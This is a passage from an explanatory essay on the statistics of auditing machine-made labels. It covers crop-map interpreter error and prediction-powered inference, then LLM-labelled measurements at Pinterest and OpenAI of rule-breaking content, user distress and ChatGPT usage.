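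Interpreters' errors are normally correlated because they all look at the same image. A picture taken before the harvest or through thin cloud will mislead all of them. McRoberts and colleagues say that a low correlation between trained interpreters should cause concern. They recommend at least three interpreters, and perhaps five or seven where one stratum is much larger than the other.

They also compared interpreters with field crews in a heavily forested county in Minnesota. Three experienced interpreters studied aerial photographs with one-metre pixels. When one map was used to define the strata, the estimated share of forest was 73.8% from the interpreters' majority labels and 72.3% from the field labels. With a second map, the figures were 65.8% and 66.8%. Interpreter error therefore changed the estimates little here, but the task was fairly easy because the team had left out plots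 that mixed forest with other land, as well as recently harvested forest with no trees on it.

According to McRoberts and colleagues, the usual formula also makes the standard error too small, by a factor of about 1.4 in the simulations and up to 2.3 in Minnesota, because it ignores uncertainty in the labels. Their correction probably overstates the problem because it counts ordinary sampling error twice. The simulation draws new true classes for the pixels on every run, so the variation between runs already includes sampling error, and the correction adds it again. Doubling a variance raises the standard error by a factor of 1.41 even if every label is right, which would explain why the factor stays near 1.4 even when seven independent interpreters have removed almost every error. The Minnesota factors come from the same method.

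### Defences and their limits

Sharper or more frequent images can help an interpreter see what the classifier could not detect. In Tigray, though, the sharpest images rarely came from the right growing season. Even with more detail, an interpreter may not be able to tell weeds from a cereal crop.

Interpreters who can't see the machine's label can't copy it. Tyukavina and colleagues give their highest rating for independence to audits that combine this blind labelling with a separate team. But a blind interpreter can still make the same mistake as the machine. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation in which each set of reference labels shared half of its errors with one map. When the maps were checked against any of these sets, the one that shared its errors appeared to be the most accurate, although some of the others were better by up to 13 percentage points.

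When two or more interpreters label the same pixels, they can catch each other's slips and show which pixels are difficult. A less laborious design has several people label only a random part of the sample, and uses their disagreements to widen the interval. Neither design helps when the interpreters all make the same mistake.

The handling of disputed pixels also matters. In the comparison of 11 maps, Kerner and colleagues discarded every point on which the interpreters disagreed, to keep only reliable labels. Those points were probably the hardest to classify, so discarding them may make the maps look more accurate than they are. The remaining points are also no longer a random sample of the whole country. Tyukavina and colleagues advise keeping uncertain pixels and testing how much they affect the result. The Tigray study kept its disputed pixels and asked experts to decide.

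Checking a random part of the sample on the ground can reveal errors that all the interpreters share, and a few field-checked labels can be more useful than many ordinary ones. Tyukavina and colleagues report that 100 labels with 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 labels with 95% accuracy. In the crop example above, the typical error would likewise be smaller with the 100 better labels, at about 3.2 percentage points compared with 4.0 for the 10,000 others.

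In a war zone, such a check may be impossible in the places where it matters most. The fields visited in Tigray were in six districts, mostly near main roads. They could give a rough idea of how often interpreters mistake weeds for crops, but not a reliable rate for the whole region.

**Correcting for known error rates.** If auditors know how often the interpreters are right, they can reverse the formula:

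true share = (estimated share − (1 − r)) ÷ (2r − 1).

For the crop example, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, which is the correct 10%. The result depends heavily on r, especially for a rare class. If crops covered only 1% of the land, the interpreters would report 5.9%. An auditor who believed they were 96% accurate, rather than 95%, would correct this to 2.1%, more than double the actual share.

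Without field data, auditors can try to estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement between interpreters, a method called latent class analysis. Its standard form assumes that interpreters make mistakes independently. If they all mistake the same weeds for crops, the method will count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

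## Crop maps checked against roadside labels, and prediction-powered inference

The auditors in Ukraine and Tigray chose places at random but could not visit them. Field teams elsewhere can often visit fields and identify the crops, but they tend to label fields that are easy to reach, such as those along a road. Even if every label is correct, the labeled fields may not represent the region.

Recent attempts to correct for this build on prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines machine labels with reference labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Researchers also use it to correct the grades that language models give to other models' answers. In its original form, PPI needs a random sample.

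### How PPI estimates a share

PPI takes the average machine label over all units and adds the average error found in the reference sample:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ fⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

Here f is a machine label, Y is a reference label, N is the number of units with only a machine label, and n is the number with both. To estimate an area, the analyst labels each unit 1 if it belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't, so the average label is the share of units in the class.

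Suppose a map shows maize in 40% of a region's million fields, and auditors visit 500 fields at random. They find maize in 190 fields, 6 of which the map missed, and no maize in 26 fields that the map labeled as maize. In this sample, the map overstates the share of maize fields by (26 − 6) ÷ 500, or 4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the map's 40% gives a PPI estimate of 36%.

The reference labels alone would give 190 ÷ 500, or 38%. The two estimates differ because the map shows maize in 42% of the sampled fields but 40% of the region. By chance, the sample contained slightly too many maize fields, and PPI uses the map to correct for that.

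The variance of the estimate is

V = Var(f) ÷ N + Var(Y − f) ÷ n.

With a million fields, the first term is negligible. The second depends on how much the map's errors vary. If the auditors used only the reference labels, the variance of their estimate would depend instead on how much the crops vary. In the example, Var(Y − f) is 0.062 and Var(Y) is 0.236, so using the map shrinks the 95% margin from ±4.3 to ±2.2 percentage points. The auditors would have to visit about 1,900 fields to get that margin without the map.

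### When a map makes the estimate worse

PPI can give a wider margin of error than the reference labels alone. In the earlier example, a map was 98% accurate in a region where 1% of the land was deforested. A typical random sample of 5,000 pixels would contain 50 deforested ones. The map would miss 1 of these and wrongly mark 99 other pixels as deforested. PPI corrects the mapped total of 29,600 hectares to the true 10,000, but the false alarms make the variance of the map's errors about twice that of deforestation itself. The margin is therefore ±3,880 hectares with PPI, compared with ±2,760 from the reference labels alone.

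The remedy is to rely less on the machine labels. Tuned PPI multiplies them by a number λ:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) × Σ fⱼ − (1/n) × Σ fᵢ].

With λ at 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ at 0 it ignores the map. When N is large, the best value is

λ = Cov(Y, f) ÷ Var(f),

where Cov is again the covariance. For yes-or-no labels, λ has a simple meaning. It is the map's user's accuracy minus the share of the remaining land that really belongs to the class. In the maize example λ is 0.88 − 0.02, or 0.86, but for the deforestation map it is only 0.33. Tuning reduces the deforestation margin to ±2,280 hectares.

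Plain PPI beats the reference labels alone only when Var(f) is less than 2 × Cov(Y, f) (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). For yes-or-no labels, this means λ must be above 0.5. A map of a rare class can easily fail this test even when its overall accuracy is very high.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proposed the tuned version in *PPI++* (2023). They found that plain PPI can also do worse than the reference labels alone when few units have only a machine label, because the first term of the variance is no longer small. The tuned version did better than both plain PPI and the reference labels alone.

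The auditor has to estimate λ from the sample, which adds some error. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, tuned PPI helps only if the correlation between machine and reference labels exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of reference labels. That threshold is 0.33 with 11 reference labels and 0.1 with 102.

### How many reference labels a map can replace

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference (PPI) on forest loss in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015. They had reference labels for 1,596 parcels of land, mostly from field visits. In each of 100 trials, they used the reference labels for a few random parcels and only the machine labels for the rest. Machine labels alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true share of forest lost. The PPI intervals were valid and narrower than those from the reference labels alone.

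PPI needed 21 reference labels to reject the hypothesis of no deforestation, and the ordinary method needed 35. These numbers serve as a comparison of interval widths, since a single correctly labelled clearing would prove that some forest had been lost.

*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, by Lu, Kluger and colleagues, uses PPI to study relationships, such as how deforestation changes with distance from a road. The method calculates the relationship from the map, adds the result from the reference labels at the sampled places, and subtracts the result from the machine labels at those same places. The gain in the next table is the number of reference labels needed for an equally narrow interval without the map, divided by the number actually used.

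| What the team tried to explain | Reference labels | Gain from PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon | 1,386 | 1.2 for distance from rivers, 1.4 for elevation |
| Tree cover in the United States | 983 | 6.5 for aridity |
| House prices in the United States | 500 | 1.5 for road length, 17.4 for income |
| Forest cover in the United States | 500 | 6.2 for elevation |

A gain of 1.2 makes the interval only 9% narrower, while a gain of 17.4 makes it about 75% narrower. The 17.4 is unusual because the team already knew incomes and house prices at all 46,418 places and took only night lights and road lengths from satellite images.

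In the last two tasks, where the team knew the true coefficients, estimates from the uncorrected map ranged from 19% too low to 64% too high. In the Amazon, the uncorrected map showed a clear relationship between deforestation and distance from rivers, but the PPI interval included zero.

The gain was modest for the area of Amazon deforestation. With 1,386 reference labels, PPI gave an estimate as precise as one from 1.8 times as many labels without a map. The map had a user's accuracy of 71% and a producer's accuracy of 69%. For a class that covers 5% to 6% of the land, those accuracies imply a gain of about 1.9, so an auditor can roughly predict how many labels a map will save before paying for the sample.

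Like any audit sample, the reference labels for PPI must be separate from the classifier's training data, or the interval will be too narrow. Zrnic and Candès's *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) lets the same labels serve both purposes. It divides them into ten parts, trains a model on nine and measures its errors on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. On Amazon data, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than reserving a tenth of the labels for tuning the model. On Amazon data with 800 reference labels, the method in *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) gave intervals 9% narrower than those of *PPI++*, about the same improvement as adding a fifth more labels.

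### An estimator from 1976

Survey statisticians knew the core of PPI long before 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that plain PPI for a mean is algebraically the same as the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues described in 1976. Tuned PPI corresponds to the generalized regression estimator, another standard survey method. Lu and colleagues note that remote sensing researchers had already studied the plain version too.

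Song and colleagues point out that survey research deals mainly with means and totals, while PPI methods cover regression coefficients and many other quantities and can use predictions from any kind of model. Mozer thinks PPI researchers could use survey theory on how to divide a sample, and survey statisticians could use the newer PPI software.

Tuned PPI is also closely related to the stratified estimator. In the maize example, the map labels 40% of fields as maize, and 184 of the 210 sampled fields in that group really were maize. Of the 290 sampled fields in the other 60%, 6 were maize. Weighting these two rates by area gives 36.3%, exactly the tuned PPI estimate. Statisticians call this post-stratification because the auditor groups the fields after drawing the sample. Lu and colleagues prove that the two methods agree closely whenever the map is large.

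Stratifying before the draw, rather than after it, lets the auditor decide where to sample. The next table compares the methods on the 98% accurate deforestation map, using 5,000 reference labels for each method.

| Method | 95% margin (hectares) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, reference labels alone | ±2,760 |
| Random sample, plain PPI | ±3,880 |
| Random sample, tuned PPI | ±2,280 |
| Stratified sample, half from mapped deforestation | ±770 |

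A simple random sample contains only about 148 pixels from the mapped deforestation, and no later calculation can make up for so few. The ±770 is somewhat theoretical, though, because about 60% of such samples would contain no missed pixels, and the usual interval computed from them would again be too narrow.

In the Amazon data the advantage was smaller, with a gain of 2.4 for a stratified sample and 1.8 for PPI. Adding PPI to the stratified sample brought almost no further improvement. PPI's strength is that it works with any map, including one made after the fieldwork.

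### Six habits of field teams

If the auditors in the maize example had visited only roadside fields, where the map overstated maize by 1 percentage point instead of 4, PPI would have given 39% instead of 36%, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the mistake. PPI assumes that labelled and unlabelled units come from the same population, and Song and colleagues list this as an assumption that the data largely can't test.

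*Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, by Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, measured how much such habits matter. Microsoft released the study in November 2026. It uses five European regions where farmers declare the crop on each parcel to claim subsidies, so the team could simulate a field campaign that labelled only some parcels and compare the result with the truth. The classifier had to separate vineyards from all other crops in four regions, and silage maize in the fifth.

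The study measures the quality of the maps, not crop area. Its score is macro-F1. For each class, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of units correctly put in the class, FP the number of commission errors and FN the number of omission errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores, with every class counting equally, however rare it is. For the 98% accurate deforestation map, F1 is 0.49 for deforestation and 0.99 for other land, so macro-F1 is 0.74.

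The usual way to get such a score is cross-validation. The analyst divides the labels into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Many crop mappers use cross-validation instead of a separate random sample, even though the labelled parcels may not resemble the region.

In each simulated campaign, the team drew 1,000 parcels according to one habit and compared the cross-validation score with the true score on 5,000 random parcels. The table shows how far cross-validation overstated macro-F1 at each habit's most harmful strength.

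| Parcels the field team favours | Smallest to largest gap in the five regions |
|---|---|
| None (random sample) | −0.008 to +0.009 |
| Near roads | −0.020 to +0.007 |
| Near settlements | −0.009 to +0.012 |
| On low ground | +0.008 to +0.115 |
| On gentle slopes | +0.022 to +0.112 |
| In one pilot region | +0.011 to +0.171 |
| Large parcels | +0.031 to +0.198 |

Collecting labels from the roadside, the habit that worries crop mappers most, barely distorted the score here. A habit distorts the score only if the classifier does better or worse on the parcels the team leaves out. In these regions, the crops near roads were evidently about as easy to classify as the rest. Large parcels were much easier to classify than small ones. The effect of a habit also varied by region. Favouring low ground inflated the score by 0.109 in Bouches-du-Rhône, France, but by only 0.008 in Osnabrück, Germany.

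Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large gaps, so most places would probably show smaller ones. But real campaigns often combine several habits.

### Weighting the labels that are too rare

Neighbouring fields are alike, so a model can score well because it is tested near its training data. Crop mappers prevent this with block cross-validation, which keeps all the labels in each 5-kilometre square together, either in training or in testing. But the test labels still come from the parcels the field team preferred, so block cross-validation did little to reduce the largest gaps.

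Zaytar and colleagues instead gave more weight to labels from conditions that the field team had under-sampled. They trained a second model to tell labelled parcels from randomly chosen ones, using numerical summaries of satellite data called embeddings. If this model gives a parcel a probability q of belonging to the labelled set, its weight is

w = (1 − q) ÷ q.

A parcel with q = 0.9, typical of the field campaign, gets a weight of 0.11. A parcel with q = 0.1, typical of places the team seldom went, gets a weight of 9, which is 81 times as large.

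Weighted PPI starts with a provisional estimate from the classifier's own probabilities on the 5,000 random parcels. If the classifier labels a parcel as a vineyard with 80% confidence, it counts as 0.8 of a correct label and 0.2 of a false alarm. The correction is the weighted average difference, across the labelled parcels, between the actual outcomes and what those probabilities implied. The team corrected the frequency of each kind of error this way and calculated macro-F1 from the results.

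The next table shows the average error of each method under the habit that was most harmful in that region.

| Region and habit | Random cross-validation | Block cross-validation | Weights without PPI | Weighted PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriška, large parcels | +0.192 | +0.181 | +0.058 | +0.065 |
| Vaucluse, pilot region | +0.170 | +0.166 | +0.067 | +0.065 |
| Hérault, large parcels | +0.119 | +0.115 | +0.010 | +0.002 |
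| Bouches-du-Rhône, pilot region | +0.111 | +0.031 | −0.032 | +0.048 |
| Osnabrück, large parcels | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.004 | +0.001 |

Weighted PPI cut the largest error from 0.18 under block cross-validation to 0.07. Most of the improvement comes from the weights, since averaging only the labelled parcels with the same weights (fourth column) does about as well. Over all regions and habits, both methods cut the average size of the bias from 0.053 to 0.016.

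Weighting helps a single campaign less than these averages suggest, because it also makes each result more variable. The typical error of one run fell only from 0.057 to 0.040, and it rose in Osnabrück, where there was little bias to remove. The 95% intervals contained the true score in 89% of all runs and in 85% of those with the most harmful habits.

### Effective sample size, and what the weights assume

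Weighting costs precision because a few labels can dominate the result. Zaytar and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size from Kish's 1965 textbook on surveys:

effective n = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ².

If 100 labels have equal weights, the answer is 100. If 95 of them have a weight of 1 and the other five have a weight of 50, it is 9.5, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from nine or ten equally weighted labels. (Lu and colleagues use the same term for something else, the number of reference labels that a map can replace.)

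The team also tried weights based directly on the habit, such as parcel size, and even the exact selection chances from the simulation. The exact chances left the least bias, 0.009 on average, but their effective sample size fell as low as 12 out of 1,000, so the typical error of a single run was slightly larger than with weights from the embeddings. A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. Random cross-validation weights all 1,000 labels equally and had the largest bias.

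The weights remove the bias only if the classifier makes the same errors on labelled and unlabelled parcels that have similar inputs to the weighting model. Testing this would require reference labels from the places the team skipped. For example, weedy maize and pasture might produce identical satellite measurements, and a team driving past might skip any field it can't identify, labelling the pasture but not the weedy maize. If the classifier called both of them pasture, it would be right on every labelled field, so no weighting of those fields could reveal the mistake.

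Weighting also can't help with conditions that have no labels. In the simulations, every parcel had some chance of selection, but a real field team may never visit some places.

### Kenyan labels from helmet cameras

The team then applied weighted PPI to three sets of labels from Kenya, where nobody knows the true scores. One set, called Helmets, has 2,478 labels from roadside photographs taken with helmet cameras. Each photograph provided a crop label for the field in the picture and a non-crop label for the camera's position on the road, about 20 metres away.

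The Helmets classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.93 under random cross-validation, 0.76 under block cross-validation, and 0.61 under weighted PPI. Roadside labels did no harm in the European simulations, where the task was to tell one crop from another. But in Kenya the classifier had to separate crops from everything else, and all its non-crop examples were roads. Trees cover 44% of the region where the team applied the map, so a classifier that had learned to tell fields from roads could easily make mistakes there.

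The 0.61 estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. That interval excludes the 0.93 but includes the block cross-validation score. The effective sample size was 20, and 8 labels carried half the total weight. The weighting also overshot. Trees and shrubs cover 63% of the region but received 89% of the weight, while grassland covers 20% and received less than 1%. The direction of the change is more certain, because the estimate fell in all 30 repeated runs.

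For the other two sets, the changes were small and their intervals included zero. Zaytar and colleagues recommend publishing the PPI estimate, its interval and the effective sample size next to the cross-validation score. For the Helmets data, those figures are mainly useful as a warning that the 0.93 is unreliable. Finding out how good the map is would require collecting labels away from the roads.

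### Two random surveys and a drive through Sagarejo

Burgard, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Remote Sensing and Area Frame Sampling for Maize Area Estimation*, collected both random-survey and roadside labels in Sagarejo, a 1,550-square-kilometre district in the country of Georgia. In June 2025, field teams visited 1,160 points in one random survey and 325 in another. Other staff drove along three main roads and recorded the crop about every 100 metres, producing 1,525 labels.

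The team trained a maize map on each set of labels, then estimated the maize area with the regression estimator, the survey method that corresponds to tuned PPI. It used only labels from the random surveys for correction. A map trained on one random survey was corrected with labels from the other, so that no map was corrected with its own training labels. The table gives the estimates in square kilometres, with the standard error as a percentage of the estimate.

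| Map used | Larger survey | Smaller survey | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 (13.7%) | 80.3 (22.3%) | 59.4 (11.8%) |
| Global map from 2021 | 48.2 (12.5%) | 78.6 (22.5%) | Not given |
| Map from roadside labels | 64.9 (6.3%) | 77.4 (6.3%) | 70.1 (4.5%) |
| Map from the other random survey | 62.1 (5.3%) | 72.8 (4.9%) | 67.0 (3.6%) |

The best maps cut the standard error by more than two-thirds. The roadside map did nearly as well, although its user's accuracy for maize, checked against the larger survey, was 72%, compared with 82% for the map from the smaller survey. Roadside labels can therefore be good enough to train a map, provided a random sample supplies the correction.

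The roadside labels would have been useless for estimating the area directly. Maize made up 11% of them, which would imply about 176 square kilometres in the district, more than two and a half times the final estimate. Maize made up 30.5% of the random surveys, but these had deliberately taken extra points from places with a lot of maize. After weighting, maize covers only about 4% of the district, so the roadside labels contained too much maize. Burgard and colleagues attribute the difference between 11% and 30.5% to the roadside sample's poor coverage, but that comparison doesn't account for the extra points in the random surveys.

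The standard error of 3.6% is probably too small. With maps, the two surveys gave 62.1 and 72.8 square kilometres, a difference of 10.7. If the published standard errors were right, a difference of more than 9.5 would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The smaller survey took its 325 points from only 13 grid squares, divided among as many as eight strata, so several strata had too few squares to measure how much the squares vary.

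### When the average is right but the trend is wrong

Crops and map errors both form patterns across the landscape. These patterns can cause problems when the labels are spread unevenly and the auditor doesn't know each place's chance of being selected for labelling. Suppose a map overstates woodland by 10 percentage points in the eastern half of a country and understates it by 10 points in the western half. The national average is right, but the difference between east and west is off by 20 points. A correction that only fixes the average won't change that difference.

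Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, works out when PPI intervals fail for this reason. If the errors follow a pattern that the correction doesn't balance for the quantity of interest, some bias remains, and the usual interval doesn't account for it.

In a simulation built to show the effect, with about 400 labels, a correction designed for the average gave 95% intervals that contained the true average 95% of the time, but the true slope (the trend across the landscape) only 26% of the time. A correction designed for the slope, using the same three patterns, raised the slope's figure to 95%.

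Shirota also estimated how woodland changes from west to east across 2,665 survey sites in Estonia with known land cover, using a satellite map and a few of the survey labels. The chance that a site's label was available depended on the map and on how far east the site was. With a correction designed for the average, more labels made the intervals less reliable. They contained the true trend 93% of the time with about 100 labels, 90% with 250 and 86% with 500, because the intervals became narrower while the bias stayed the same. With the matching correction designed for the trend, they contained it 95% of the time with 250 labels and 96% with 500.

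A correction can fix the trend without fixing the average. With 250 labels, the intervals from one simple correction contained the true trend 96% of the time but the true average share of woodland only 22% of the time. An auditor can't calculate the remaining bias without the missing reference labels.

Using each site's known chance of selection removes this bias, whatever pattern the map's errors follow. The intervals then covered the slope 95% of the time in the simulation and 94% in Estonia with 250 labels.

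## Rare content and private conversations counted by language models

A company that runs an online service has a complete log of what its users see or write, so it can draw a sample in which every post or conversation has a known chance of selection. Many crop surveyors can't do this. But the content that worries people most may account for only one view in a thousand, and private conversations are hard to audit because somebody would have to read them.

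### A daily sample at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest that estimates the share of each day's views that went to posts breaking a particular rule. User reports can't supply this figure, because many people don't report the rule-breaking posts they see and some seek them out.

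A plain random sample would contain very few violations. Pinterest already has models that give each post a risk score, s, so the system makes a post's chance of selection proportional to

C × (s + ε),

where C is the number of views the post received that day. The small constant ε gives even the safest-looking posts some chance of selection. Posts without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median.

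The estimate then removes the effect of this uneven sampling:

estimated prevalence = Σ (Cᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (Cᵢ ÷ pᵢ).

Yᵢ is 1 if post i breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the post's chance of selection on each draw. The views cancel out, so a sampled post's weight is roughly 1 ÷ s.

Suppose a sample of 100 posts contains 40 with a risk score of 0.8 and 60 with a score of 0.02. Of the high-risk posts, 30 break the rule, and all the low-risk posts are harmless. Violations make up 30% of the sample, but each high-risk post has a weight of 1.25 and each low-risk post a weight of 50, so the estimated prevalence is 37.5 ÷ 3,050, or 1.2%. If one low-risk post were labelled a violation, correctly or by mistake, the estimate would rise to 2.9%.

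Poor risk scores, like a poor map, widen the interval without biasing the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, severely degraded scores made the interval 63% wider but left the average estimate within 0.3% of the truth. Relying too heavily on the scores also widens the interval. When the team raised the scores to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

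A language model labels the sampled posts, using a description of the rule that policy specialists have reviewed. Before Pinterest adopts a new measure, the model's labels must match the specialists' labels and the majority vote of three human reviewers closely enough. People then keep checking a random part of the daily sample. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone, and Pinterest has run the system every day for over a year.

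In three policy areas, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but not the results.

In one policy area, the recall of different language models ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer to 4 points above it. If a new model lowered recall from 90% to 76%, the number of violations found would fall by about 16% with no change in what users saw. That drop is well above the smallest change the system is meant to detect. The European logging estimates had the opposite problem, because their detector got better. Dobi and colleagues use a fixed model version where they can, and test every update against the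 specialists' labels.

### When most of the positives are false

For rare content, false positives matter more than missed violations. Let r be the model's recall, and let f be its false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless views that it labels as violations. Czaplewski's formula for map errors then gives

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

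true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f).

The correction for crop interpreters in war zones is the special case in which the labeller is equally accurate on both kinds of unit.

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%. In a million views, the model finds 900 of the 1,000 violations and adds 9,990 false alarms. The measured rate is therefore 1.089%, almost eleven times the true one. The correction gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which equals the true 0.1%.

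But if the auditor believes the false positive rate is 0.8%, the same formula gives 0.32%, more than three times the truth. If the auditor believes it is 1.2%, the result is negative. A mistake about recall changes the estimate much less. Assuming recall is 80% instead of 90% gives 0.11%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with PPI. The next table applies the paper's variance formulas to the example to show how many randomly chosen views people would have to label to get a 95% margin of ±0.05 percentage points, if the model has labelled a practically unlimited number.

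| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 194,000 |
| Plain PPI | 154,000 |
| Human labels alone | 15,400 |
| Tuned PPI | 14,200 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs over twelve times as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the model. It subtracts one number from another that is nearly equal, so even a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error relative to the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that tuned PPI is the most precise method possible for yes-or-no labels under this sampling design.

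Changing how the views are sampled helps more than changing the formula. If the auditor stratified the views by the model's label and used Neyman allocation to divide the human labels between the strata, about 2,600 human labels would be enough in theory. But about four in five such samples would contain no violations that the model missed, so the usual interval would be too narrow.

Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate by default. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system should detect. For a measured rate of 0.1%, the first limit is a false positive rate of 0.01%. Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 harmless posts and find no false positives to show that the model was within that limit, by the 3/n rule from the job-postings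 audit. Dobi and colleagues plan their human checks around the number of harmless posts but don't publish that number.

When the measured rate changes suspiciously, specialists re-examine the violations that most affect the estimate. This can uncover false positives but not missed violations. According to Dobi and colleagues, most false positives are borderline posts, so a rise in false positives may still mean users are seeing worse content.

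### Error rates from another population

A classifier's false positive rate depends on the mix of content it is applied to. Suppose the model never flags plainly harmless posts but wrongly flags 20% of borderline ones, such as medical photographs under a rule against nudity. If borderline posts account for 5% of harmless views on the site, the false positive rate there is 1%. If they make up only 4% of the harmless posts in a test set, the rate measured on the test set is 0.8%. Applying the test set's rate to the site is the mistake that produced an estimate of 0.32% when the true prevalence was 0.1%, and it can happen even when every label in the test set is correct.

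Weighting by views can cause the same problem. If popular posts are harder to judge than obscure ones, a test set that counts every post equally will understate the errors in a figure based on views. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people check posts drawn from the same random sample as the estimate, with the same weights.

An auditor can easily borrow error rates from elsewhere for the Rogan–Gladen formula, because it needs only two numbers. But PPI needs reference labels from the population the auditor is measuring. For both methods, Chen and colleagues assume that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the whole. Companies that publish statistics about private conversations often can't or won't meet this condition.

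### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

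In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, but the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the user percentages into about 560,000 people a week for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other categories, based on 800 million weekly users.

An automated system flagged the conversations. OpenAI published no error rates for the system and no uncertainty intervals for the estimates, though it said they came from an initial analysis and might change materially. It explained that achieving useful recall means accepting some false positives, and compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

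That is a sensible choice for a system that looks for people who need help, since a missed crisis is worse than an unnecessary helpline number, but it inflates a count. Suppose the system wrongly flags 0.1% of users who show no suicidal signs and finds 80% of those who do. The published 0.15% would then correspond to a true rate of 0.06%, or about 500,000 people. If it wrongly flags only 0.02% and finds half of the cases, the true rate would be 0.26%, or about 2.1 million people. Nothing OpenAI published shows which of these is closer to the truth.

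The shares of messages give a small clue to whether the flags were random mistakes. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users and more than 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a study of the chatbot's use. That is about 26 messages per user. If the average was similar in October, each user flagged for emotional attachment had about five flagged messages. Isolated random mistakes would mostly produce one per user, so the system was probably responding to something that persisted. That could be real attachment or a long romantic story written with the chatbot's help.

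More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from new and older models. They judged whether ChatGPT had responded well, not whether the system had flagged the right users. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If clinicians agreed no better about which users were in distress, the reference labels would be uncertain even in an audit where people read the conversations.

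### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a study of ordinary use of the chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The team included OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. Deming writes that GPT-5 labelled single messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context. It sorted the labelled messages into 24 topics and classified, among other things, whether each was related to work.

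HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million. At either size, sampling error on the overall shares is a small fraction of a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels and from the users the sample leaves out. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the study excludes business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in.

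To protect privacy, no one on the research team read users' messages. The team instead compared the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats from people given free access to a chatbot. Deming says the results are in an appendix. According to Thoughtful Technologist, the check covered only 149 WildChat conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed. The model's error rate on WildChat may also differ from its error rate on ChatGPT's own traffic.

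This is enough to support some of the findings, such as the rise in the share of messages unrelated to work from 53% to 73% in a year. If the model were right only 90% of the time on both kinds of message, the Rogan–Gladen correction would change these figures to 54% and 79%, a larger rise. GPT-5 labelled the messages from both years, so the rise can't come from a change of classifier, although the messages may have become easier or harder to label.

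The evidence is much weaker for small categories. Deming reports that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, and uses this figure to reject the claim that therapy and companionship are the main use of generative AI. If that topic were equally common in WildChat, 149 conversations would include about three examples, too few to measure recall. Even if the model made no false positives on the other 146, its false positive rate could be as high as 2%, enough to produce the whole 1.9%. The true share could be several times larger or smaller. Still, the model would have to miss the great majority of such messages for the topic to be as common as practical guidance, which accounts for 28%.

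### Anthropic's summaries of conversations

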